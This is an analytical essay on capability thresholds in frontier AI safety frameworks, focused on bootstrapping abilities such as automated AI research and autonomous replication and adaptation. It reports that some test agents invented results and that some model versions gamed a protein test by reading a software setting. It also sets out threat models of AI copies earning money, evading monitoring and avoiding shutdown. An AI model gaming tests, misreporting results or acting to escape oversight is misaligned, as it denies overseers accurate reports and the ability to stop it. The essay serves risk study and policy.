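# Dangerous capability thresholds set on early enabling abilities rather than on the final harm

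## What is a bootstrapping step, and what does a threshold on one do?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which severe risks it will test its most capable models for and what it will do if a model poses one. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such frameworks. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one, including the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

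A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. If a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls X a "tripwire capability". The analyst Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, according to the newsletter Transformer. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky went on to propose six future abilities that might deserve such a commitment.

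A conditional commitment lets a company commit to safeguards before the risk exists, without adding them to weaker models that do not need them. Anthropic (2026) described its policy as an attempt to address risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge quickly.

The "then" half usually covers how the company limits misuse of the model once customers have access to it, and how well the company guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that one common use for tests of dangerous abilities is to set the thresholds that trigger such security requirements.

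### How a threshold works in practice

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. A model reaches Critical when it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and the safeguards must then be in place while OpenAI is still developing the model.

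To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the threshold may be near. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that weighs them with other evidence and can ask for slower, more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies. The group then recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Applying a threshold therefore takes more judgment than its if-then form suggests. Anthropic found its own pre-set levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

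OpenAI followed this procedure with Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. Because of Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model and began monitoring all internal use in which it could operate software tools.

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend the framework to cover training and deployment together. By November, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before each new stage of its development.

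### From a model to a harm

Each threshold should be based on a threat model, which is a stated causal path from a capability to a harm that names the actor, the steps and the obstacles. For a biological attack, the actor might be someone with basic scientific training. OpenAI divides the steps into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and suspects that one of the main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, which people mostly learn at the bench. Once a company has described this path, it can ask which abilities an AI model would need to remove the obstacles, and set the threshold at those abilities.

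Some paths are much longer, and the early part of them has nothing to do with weapons. One might run like this:

1. A model completes long tasks without a person directing it.
2. It earns money and rents computers, so that it can run more copies of itself.
3. It does AI research, and improves itself or the models that come after it.
4. One of the improved models gains the skill for a severe attack, such as designing a new pathogen or breaking into well-defended systems.
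5. A person uses that model to attack, or the model attacks on its own, and many people die.

A bootstrapping step is an ability that lets an AI system, or the people who run it, gain further abilities or resources. Steps 2 and 3 on this path are bootstrapping steps, and a threshold on either one requires safeguards while the skill for the attack may still be missing. A harm threshold is a capability threshold defined by what the model could do toward one named harm. On this path it sits at step 4, directly before the attack.

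Companies differ on whether to have such thresholds. In METR's comparison, six of the twelve frameworks cover automated AI research, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon. Meta and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, cover only biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Fewer companies cover the earning and renting in step 2. OpenAI calls this autonomous replication and adaptation, and lists it among the abilities it studies but has not yet set thresholds for.

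The middle of the path is a forecast. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as writing that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". OpenAI worries that if it does happen without sufficient safeguards, AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, and people could lose practical control over how AI develops.

A model can also become dangerous without taking every bootstrapping step itself, because people can pay for the computers and human researchers can make it better at biology or hacking through ordinary training. Astra reached High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity while OpenAI still placed it below High in self-improvement. A company relying only on the self-improvement threshold would have had no trigger for either. This is a reason to use bootstrapping thresholds in addition to harm thresholds, as OpenAI does.

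### Two thresholds side by side

The contrast is easiest to see in OpenAI's own wording for the High level in two of its categories.

| | Biology and chemistry, High | AI self-improvement, High |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Give a novice meaningful help that enables the novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant |
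| Compared with what | The tools available in 2021 | The same researchers' position in 2024 |
| The risk OpenAI attaches to it | More likely and more frequent terror attacks by groups other than states | Self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, so preparations for the Critical level must be well advanced |
| What OpenAI must do | Meet its High standard for security, and for safeguards against misuse before outside release | Meet its High standard for security |

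The biology threshold is set close to the final harm. Once a novice has made a known pathogen with a model's help, the only remaining step is to release it, and it is clear who would suffer and roughly how.

In the self-improvement column, OpenAI describes an engineer's assistant that writes code and runs experiments, which is work companies pay a great deal for. The risk entry mentions no injury to anyone. In it, OpenAI says that by this point the company should have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security, because it will need all of them at the Critical level. OpenAI describes that level without naming an attack, as AI research moving so fast that the company's current oversight would no longer be enough to identify and reduce new risks, including the risk of losing control of the system itself.

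The required safeguards differ accordingly. For the biology threshold, OpenAI has to stop people from using the model for a particular purpose. For self-improvement at the High level, there is no particular misuse to block, and OpenAI requires only tighter security.

### Early signs and late signs

A leading indicator appears before the event it signals, while a lagging indicator appears only once the event is under way. The lead time of a threshold is the time between a model crossing it and a model being able to cause the harm. If a threshold gives a company six months of lead time and a safeguard takes a year to build, the safeguard will be six months late.

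Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches Critical self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist (the leading indicator) or if it has made AI progress run at five times the 2024 pace for several months (the lagging indicator). The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the lagging indicator is met too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure is roughly right if "several months" means seven, because seven months at five times the 2024 pace equal 35 months at the 2024 pace. But either indicator is enough, so the delay matters only if OpenAI fails to recognise a superhuman research scientist when it has one. That is possible, since the framework contains no agreed test for one, and it seems a better objection than the delay alone.

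A harm threshold can be a leading indicator too. The High level in biology, for example, is supposed to come before any attack. By moving a threshold to an earlier step, a company can hope for more lead time, but it will be less certain that the harm will follow at all.

### Three reasons for gating on an ability

Gating on an ability means making safeguards depend on whether a model has it. A company might do this because the ability leads to harm by itself, because it speeds the development of other dangerous abilities, or because it merely tends to occur alongside them and is easier to test. People who argue about early thresholds often don't specify which reason they mean, and the arguments for and against differ for each.

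The biology threshold is based on direct harm. To dispute it, a sceptic has to identify an obstacle that the model does not remove. For example, novices with an excellent adviser might still fail at the bench or be unable to obtain the materials. Researchers can study this by giving novices a model and watching them work in a laboratory. The results so far have not been decisive. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind and called the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out by the time such studies finished.

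When OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category in 2025, it described the risk as a rapid and hard-to-track increase in AI capabilities, with consequences that would be hard to predict. This reason for a threshold does not depend on any one harm, because faster research could make every dangerous ability arrive sooner. A sceptic can grant that a model is a superb research engineer and still reject the threshold, by arguing that something else, such as the supply of computing power, would stop better engineering from speeding up AI progress as a whole.

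Correlation is the weakest of the three reasons, but the most convenient. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for industry-wide limits on capability. They favour basing the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. The idea is that, although predicting text well is not itself harmful, models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable in general, and perplexity is easy to compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged two weaknesses. Perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and they do not reflect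 the gains that a model makes by reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without any change in its perplexity.

Tests for harm thresholds also rely on correlation, because a company can't let novices make a weapon to see whether a model helps them. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI asked the model to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect what the protein does. OpenAI acknowledged that this ability is not a threat in itself, and used it as a stand-in for the ability to design more dangerous pathogens. Such stand-ins can fail. In another protein test, which OpenAI has since retired, the model had to find the working candidates among five without being told how many there were. Some intermediate versions of the model worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that there was exactly one. When a test for a harm threshold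 is flawed, the reason for the threshold still holds, and OpenAI can write a better test. But if correlation is the reason for the threshold itself, the threshold loses its justification once the correlation breaks.

A threshold can rest on more than one reason. OpenAI sets a threshold on cyber ability because attackers could use that ability to automate and scale up their attacks, which is a direct harm. But it also notes that a model that had this ability and could act alone for long periods might get past the company's own monitoring, which would undermine its control of every other risk.

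The reasons also lead to different responses. If automated research brings dangerous abilities forward, slowing the automation delays them. If it only occurs alongside them, slowing it achieves little, and the company would do better to respond to a crossed threshold by testing for the dangerous abilities directly. The two reasons are easy to confuse, as in the forum critic's proposal that OpenAI halt when models reach a two-month time horizon on METR's tests, meaning that they succeed half of the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. The critic may think such models would speed up AI research, or may only be using the time horizon as a convenient measure of how capable they have become.

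The complaint that an early threshold names no harm is correct about the wording of the self-improvement threshold, but it does not settle much by itself. A defender who relies on acceleration can accept this complaint, but must show that automated research would bring about some dangerous ability sooner than people could prepare for it.

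## Why act on an early ability before any model can cause the harm?

If a company starts building safeguards only when it finds a dangerous ability in a model, the model will go without them until they are finished. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test weaker models for early warning signs before each large training run, and delay the run if the results were bad enough. The paper appeared four months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, and its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. Its list of nine dangerous abilities already included two bootstrapping steps, AI development and self-proliferation. A self-proliferating model breaks out of the computers it runs on and pays for more machines itself.

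In his first paper on if-then commitments, for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky added that dangerous abilities could emerge rapidly, while the main safeguards take a long time to develop. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

With its steps spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Developers cannot predict well which dangerous abilities a future model will have, or when.
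2. The safeguards against those abilities take long to build.
3. Developers test their models at intervals, and the tests understate what the models can do.
4. Nobody can undo some of the harms.
5. So the trigger for the safeguards must sit well before the harm.

### Predicting a dangerous ability

Developers have a poor record of anticipating particular abilities. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. They also point out that some abilities emerge only at greater scale, which is a problem for their own proposal because tests on weaker models would give no warning of those abilities.

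Anthropic ran into a related problem with its safety buffer, the deliberate gap between the level at which a test triggers safeguards and the level at which a model would be dangerous. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale, which roughly means the computing power that goes into a model. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that in one risk area it had not designed its tests to establish this buffer and could not confidently predict it with its techniques. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, so it could not reliably tell whether it was meeting the sixfold requirement. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it said it might need quantitative predictions later.

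Overall progress is easier to predict than specific dangerous abilities. METR tracks it by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line does. A developer can therefore roughly predict how capable its models will be in a year without knowing whether they could help someone make a pathogen. Premise 1 holds for specific dangerous abilities, but much less for general capability.

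### Slow safeguards and late tests

Anthropic's history gives a rough idea of how long safeguards take to build. Its September 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards, named ASL-3, once models could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Its teams were still building them in October 2024, and Anthropic switched them on in May 2025, 20 months after the policy was published. A company in a hurry might have been faster. Anthropic later said that the costs had been reasonable.

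Stronger safeguards look much harder to build. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. No lead time that a single company could plan for would be enough to reach that level of security.

The argument fails for safeguards that are quick and cheap. Karnofsky accepts this, since a company can put them in place as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible and needs no threshold to decide when.

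Testing adds to the delay. If a model crosses a threshold just after one round of tests, the developer may not find out until the next. Anthropic first tested every three months, finished one round three days late, and then lengthened the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine covered when or how often to test, and seven covered bringing out a model's full ability in tests.

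Tests can understate or overstate a model's ability. Some of Anthropic's tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This could have hidden some of the model's ability, although the company thought it unlikely to have hidden much. On the other hand, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that on METR tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had scored as successes. The argument for acting early still holds, because a developer can't rule out that a model is more capable than its scores suggest.

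The premise about irreversible harm limits how widely the argument applies. If a model were very good at fraud, Karnofsky expects that banks would respond to the first incidents by investing in better detection, which might greatly reduce the danger before the losses became very large. Society can safely learn from experience with harms like these, but not with an engineered pandemic or with stolen model weights, which the thief can copy and keep. The Carnegie Endowment paper also concedes that if a risk builds up through many smaller incidents, it may be better to notice and react than to commit in advance.

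### How far ahead the trigger must sit

"Well before the harm" is vague, but simple arithmetic can make it more exact. Suppose that the harm requires a time horizon k times as long as the one at which the threshold triggers, and that horizons double every d months. The lead time is then the number of doublings needed to multiply the horizon by k, times the length of each doubling:

lead time = d × log₂(k)

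If k is 8, for example, the horizon has to double three times. At seven months per doubling, the lead time is 21 months.

For the safeguards to be ready, the lead time must cover the time needed to build them plus the longest time a crossing could go unnoticed. A company that needs 12 months to build them and tests every 3 months needs 15 months of lead time. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow by a factor of 4.4 in 15 months, so the horizon at which a model could cause the harm must be at least 4.4 times the trigger horizon. If they double every four months, it must be at least about 13.5 times the trigger horizon.

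The last column of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that the harm requires tasks of 160 hours, about a month of human work.

| Doubling time | Gap needed, tests every 3 months | Gap needed, tests every 6 months | Trigger for a 160-hour harm, tests every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.4 times | 5.9 times | 36 hours |
| 4 months | 13.5 times | 22.6 times | 12 hours |
| 3 months | 32 times | 64 times | 5 hours |

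Less frequent testing increases the required gap more when progress is faster. Moving from testing every three months to every six raises the gap by about a third if the doubling time is seven months, and doubles it if the doubling time is three months.

METR's estimates span this range, depending on the start year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the full series since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023, and 88.6 days for models since 2024. METR corrected a calculation error in March 2026, and Metavert puts the corrected figure since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 104 to 158.

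The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The pace may change again. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, takes up a large share of computing spending. This will be hard to check with METR's current tasks, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. That is also a problem for the first row of the table, where a company would have to recognise a 36-hour horizon.

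Individual measurements are uncertain too. METR's January 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The top of that interval is 4.3 times the bottom, a little over two doublings, or about nine months of lead time at the pace since 2023. A company that planned for 15 months could have lost more than half of that time to measurement error alone.

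Time horizon is only a proxy for danger, however. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. In other fields METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and models do worse on messier work. A long horizon in programming is weak evidence about whether a novice could grow a virus in a lab. No one has established what horizon a given harm would require, so k is a guess. The formula can still show how quickly the required gap widens as progress speeds up, and that a fixed buffer such as Anthropic's sixfold one can't be right at every speed. If that buffer had been a sixfold increase in time horizon, it would have given 18 months at a seven-month doubling time and about 10 at a four-month one.

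A company also needs less lead time if it is really prepared to halt development and keep the model locked away while it builds the safeguards. The lead time then has to cover only the gap between tests. With tests every three months, the trigger could be set 1.3 times below the harm for a doubling time of seven months, or 1.7 times below it for a doubling time of four months. In METR's comparison, eight of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting development. But stopping for a year is expensive, and competitors may carry on. The case for an early trigger is therefore stronger if one doubts that a company would stop.

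According to METR, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act now asks the companies that sign it to define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached. This requirement keeps at least one tier ahead of the model but does not specify how far ahead.

### Thresholds that shorten the time left

A company worried about biological weapons could set its biology threshold at a much lower level of skill. The argument so far therefore doesn't require a bootstrapping step, and the case for using AI research instead depends on further claims.

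Karnofsky expects AI systems to become good at AI research before they become good at research in general, because developers are especially likely to train for it, experiments give fast feedback, and the work requires little physical presence. He suggests that it may therefore make sense to test for this ability first, as an early sign of similar abilities in fields such as robotics and surveillance, even if AI systems' research never creates a feedback loop in AI progress. This argument relies on a correlation between the abilities, so its strength depends on correctly guessing which one comes first.

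The stronger reason to act early is that AI could speed up AI research. In 2024 Karnofsky estimated that the top AI teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. A model that could do their work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more, because a company can run many copies. AI progress could then accelerate dramatically, and the other dangerous abilities could arrive sooner.

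Unlike crossing an ordinary threshold, crossing a self-improvement threshold may speed up later progress, which would shorten the lead time. If progress doubles in speed immediately after the trigger, d is halved, and 12 months of lead time become 6. If the doubling begins four months after the trigger, the remaining eight months become four, for a total of eight. At least one company plans for a doubling. Anthropic sets its AI research threshold at twice the pace of progress in 2018–2024, though this does not show that research has in fact sped up.

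The best remedy is to place the trigger before the speed-up begins. Suppose a company needs 15 months between the trigger and the harm, but expects only 6 between the start of the speed-up and the harm. The trigger then has to come 9 months before the speed-up. If the horizon doubles every four months, the trigger should be set at a horizon about 4.8 times shorter than the one at which the speed-up starts. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement makes sense by this reasoning, because it comes before the Critical level, at which research moves too fast for the company to oversee.

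Faster research could also speed up work on safeguards. If AI systems write the monitoring software and test the filters, a job that took 12 months might take 6, and the safeguards would roughly keep pace with the models. But some preparations depend on people and institutions. Karnofsky's list for this threshold includes regulatory oversight, international coordination, and a plan against AI systems that seek power for themselves, ideally one with wide support among researchers. Faster AI research won't make governments negotiate twice as fast, and the danger is greatest where safeguards can't speed up along with the abilities they guard against.

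### If the future is that unpredictable

A sceptic could use the first premise to argue against early thresholds. If developers can't predict which dangerous abilities a model will have, they can't predict that automated research will lead to them either. They might cross the early threshold and find no harm for ten years, or the harm might occur by some other route without anyone having crossed it. A trigger several steps before the harm would therefore carry very little information. If capability is predictable, the sceptic continues, the early threshold is still unhelpful, because a company can forecast the harm and time its safeguards accordingly.

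Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies setting capability thresholds seem mostly to ask whether an ability could possibly cause large-scale harm, and to neglect how likely that is. The thresholds can then be too strict, because other factors may prevent the harm. For instance, malicious people might have no access to the model, or society might have strengthened its defences. More such factors can intervene when there are more steps between the threshold and the harm.

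Acting early makes sense partly because general capability has followed a fairly steady trend, while particular dangerous abilities have come as surprises. An early threshold lets a company use that trend to prepare for dangers it can't predict individually. If the company has reason to think that faster research would bring forward dangers from both biology and hacking, it doesn't have to know which field the danger will come from.

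A company can justify an early threshold by showing that the probability of harm has risen, without predicting when the harm will occur or which ability will cause it. For example, it might put the chance of one of its models enabling a catastrophe within the next 15 months at 1 per cent today, and at 10 per cent once its models do most of its research. If it needs 15 months to prepare, it has to decide whether to start while the chance is still 10 per cent, because it won't have enough time if it waits until it is certain.

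Uncertainty about the speed of progress is another reason to act earlier, provided that the early ability raises the probability of harm. A 13.5-fold gap gives 26 months of lead time if horizons double every seven months, 15 if they double every four, and 11 if they double every three. A company that doesn't know which rate will apply has to plan for 11 months if it wants to be confident of being ready.

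The disagreement is over that proviso, which has little evidence behind it. The rise from 1 to 10 per cent is invented, and nobody has a measured figure to replace it. Karnofsky himself calls some of the dangers he links to automated research "speculative and highly debatable". Koessler and colleagues suggest deciding how much risk is acceptable, mapping the paths from an ability to the harm, and using the map to find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. They add that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and should inform a threshold without determining it. For now, a company can give reasons to think that automated research raises the risk, but it can't say by how much.

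How strong the evidence must be depends on the safeguard. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, many different threats call for the same protections. Strong security for model weights would probably help even against risks nobody has thought of yet, so a modest rise in the probability of harm may be enough to justify it. Halting development for a year would require a much better-supported estimate, because a false alarm would then cost the company far more.

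## Is the ability to survive and replicate without human help a good warning sign?

The first enabling ability that companies used as a threshold was autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. An AI system with this ability could earn enough money to cover its own costs, run copies of itself and get around new obstacles without human help. In 2023 Anthropic made early signs of ARA a trigger for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also included it in their first frameworks. By the middle of 2025 all three had stopped using it as a trigger.

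### The tests of 2023

The idea came from the group that is now METR, at that time ARC Evals. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, consider a system capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- earn an income, whether by honest freelancing or by online crime;
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into more computers to run on;
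- set up its weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a plan isn't working and try a different one.

Kinniment and colleagues left escaping from the developer's computers off the list because they wanted the threshold to hold even if someone leaked or stole the weights. A stolen model is already outside those computers, and the thief could train it further to bring out its abilities.

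They worried mainly that ARA would make every other risk harder to limit. A developer normally asks what harm a model could do in the settings where people use it. If the model could spread outside human control, the developer would have to ask what thousands or millions of copies could do over several years. The copies might train more advanced successors or get better at designing biological weapons. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could cause serious harm at that scale. A low score on a biology test would therefore be much less reassuring if the model were capable of ARA.

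To see how close existing models were, the researchers built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Each agent consisted of a model and a scaffolding program, software that carries out the model's chosen actions and returns the results to it. All four could run commands on a computer, and three could also browse the web and hand parts of a task to new copies of the model.

Each agent attempted the same 12 tasks, from finding a password in a computer's files to running a complete phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. A person supervised the runs, intercepted messages to the outside world, and overrode the model when it refused. The researchers wanted to know what the models could do, whether or not they were inclined to do it.

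The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed another 3. The best agent, which used GPT-4, finished four of the twelve tasks, and no agent finished any of the other eight. In the phishing task, the best agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a stranger with the same name as the student, made an unconvincing copy of a university login page, and got stuck clicking on the wrong part of a website. Other agents invented results, blamed the wrong cause for an error, or shut down their own processes.

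Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). They had chosen tasks easier than ARA, so a system that could survive on its own should have passed most or all of them. But a model could pass all 12 and still be unable to survive, especially since the researchers supplied account credentials for most tasks. Their agents often failed to open such accounts themselves.

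The reassurance also applied only to those particular agents. Better scaffolding or further training might produce much more capable agents from the same models. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, even though OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and harmless, not to improve at ARA. The early version could also take in less text at a time, which may explain part of the difference.

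The bigger difficulty for an early threshold is that models might gain the ability abruptly. Kinniment and colleagues knew of no evidence that performance on such tasks improves smoothly as models grow. They had included varied obstacles so that scores would not jump when a single skill improved, but they still would not rule out the ability in models trained with 100 times the effective compute, unless developers also tested those models during training. (Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power.) Developers get very little lead time if models fail the test badly in one round and pass it in the next.

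### Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic consulted ARC Evals when it wrote its first policy, which gave two grounds for requiring ASL-3 safeguards for a model: "autonomous replication in the lab" and a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. The replication test would use simpler precursors to full replication, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, from ordinary programming to attacks on deliberately weak test systems.

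A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. With five tasks, it has to pass three. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the model's chance of passing a task is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

| Success rate on a single attempt | Chance of passing one task | Chance of meeting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
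| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model that failed nine attempts out of ten would usually have met the threshold. Anthropic set the threshold this low because it expected that a model with a 10 per cent success rate could easily be improved to a much higher one.

A model has to be far more reliable to survive on its own than to pass a set of separate tests. If survival required five such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, a model with a 10 per cent success rate would manage it once in 100,000 tries. Retrying would help a great deal, but only if the model could continue after a failure. A model that has run out of money, or whose cloud provider has closed its account, may not get a second attempt. The fourth ability on METR's list, noticing failure and changing strategy, therefore matters more for survival than for passing separate tests.

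Anthropic did not think that a model at this level could survive. It described the ASL-3 level as an early stage and sketched what might come later:

| Stage in the 2023 policy | What the model can do | What Anthropic expected |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 | Pass half of the precursor tasks when nobody intervenes | The model would be unlikely to persist in the real world or get past even simple security |
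| ASL-4, an early guess | Replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely | People could still stop or control it with a focused effort |
| Possibly above ASL-4 | Survive for the long term | Concerted human resistance might not be enough |

At the first stage, Anthropic saw only a small risk from replication itself. Someone might steal the model, and later improvements might then enable it to survive and spread. Stronger security for the weights was a sensible response. But the ASL-3 safeguards were designed largely to prevent human misuse. They also required experts to check that customers could not use the model for catastrophic attacks, which would do little about a model replicating by itself.

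The package could also delay training, because Anthropic had to pause and analyse the risk if a model met the threshold before the security was ready. It could resume if it found that the test had been too strict, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy.

### Why the companies withdrew it

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) changed the ARA threshold to a checkpoint. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it came to better understand the threats. It now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

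The tasks still took an expert two to eight hours, but Anthropic now described them as advanced software engineering tasks, possible precursors to either replication or automated AI research. If a model could do a wide range of them, Anthropic would test more and speed up its preparations. It also aimed to have its ASL-3 security ready, or nearly ready, by then. The stronger safeguards were required only at a new threshold for automated AI research.

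Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the checkpoint but mentioned autonomous replication only in brackets, as an example of an ability that might deserve similar attention. In 2024 Anthropic had promised to update its list of thresholds for additional risks when a model reached the checkpoint. The 2025 version of the checkpoint left out that promise, although Anthropic still intended to start testing for additional risks when a model reached it.

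Anthropic's reason for the change is convincing, but only for the first stage. Anthropic said in 2023 that a model at that stage would probably not last long in the real world. This doesn't explain why neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version has a threshold for the second stage, at which a model can support itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely.

OpenAI dropped its thresholds for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) for a different reason. Its first Preparedness Framework covered both self-replication and AI research in a category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI split the category, keeping thresholds for AI self-improvement and moving ARA to its Research Categories, which have none. It considered the threat model for ARA "not yet sufficiently mature", so ARA did not meet its criteria for thresholds.

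Google DeepMind's first framework included a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of themselves. The company removed the level in a later version.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasons call for different remedies. A company can raise the level if it was too low, as Anthropic believed. But if the path from replication to severe harm is unclear, which was OpenAI's reason, a higher level would be just as arbitrary until someone works out that path. Neither reason implies that a self-sustaining AI system would be harmless.

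The wording of Anthropic's first policy makes it hard to judge whether the company moved the threshold because its models were getting close to it. Anthropic defined the threshold by the success rate on a list of tasks, but described those tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change, so nobody outside the company could say exactly which test a model had to pass.

In 2024 Anthropic gave up fixed tests. It argued that they could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold they stood for, and it committed to making a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. A written case can include more of the evidence than a score can, but it also leaves more to the company's judgement, so outsiders have less to hold the company to.

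Models have since reached the task length Anthropic chose, which was two to eight hours. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks of 320 minutes, while the 2023 test required success on only one attempt in ten. METR's tasks are not the ones Anthropic planned, but a model of this kind would probably have met the old threshold easily. Meeting it would have made little practical difference, because Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were already in place, and it would not have shown that the model could earn a living.

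### Could anyone remove it?

As the companies' interest in ARA declined, some researchers were arguing that it deserved far more attention. Segerie (2024), then at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, made the case in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. He believes that ARA with full adaptation would be a point of no return. His argument runs roughly as follows:

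1. A developer publishes the weights of a capable model, or someone leaks them.
2. The model earns enough to pay for the computers it runs on, and makes more copies.
3. It learns to avoid detection and shutdown, so that nobody can remove every copy.
4. Copies that preserve themselves and gain resources outlast those that don't, and over time this changes the abilities and goals of the population.
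5. People gradually lose control.

On the third step, Segerie says that restarting the machines of every cloud provider would not be enough, because some copies could lie dormant on private computers and people could download the model and start it again. Shutting down the internet would cut off the logistics that supply cities with food. He puts the probability that full adaptation would lead to an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60 per cent. He does not derive the number, so it is best read as a statement of how worried he is.

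He is much less worried about early versions. He expects them to be "very dumb" and thinks people could probably stop them if they caused enough disruption, though he is unsure how competently society would respond. His view is close to Anthropic's in 2023. Both consider a model that can copy itself but can't adapt well to be a limited danger, and the 2023 tests measured abilities at or below that stage.

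Segerie thinks the transition could be very sudden because the model only has to earn more than its computing costs. Suppose that each copy earns e dollars an hour and pays c dollars an hour for computing, and that starting another copy costs s dollars. The number of copies then doubles in about

s / (e − c) hours.

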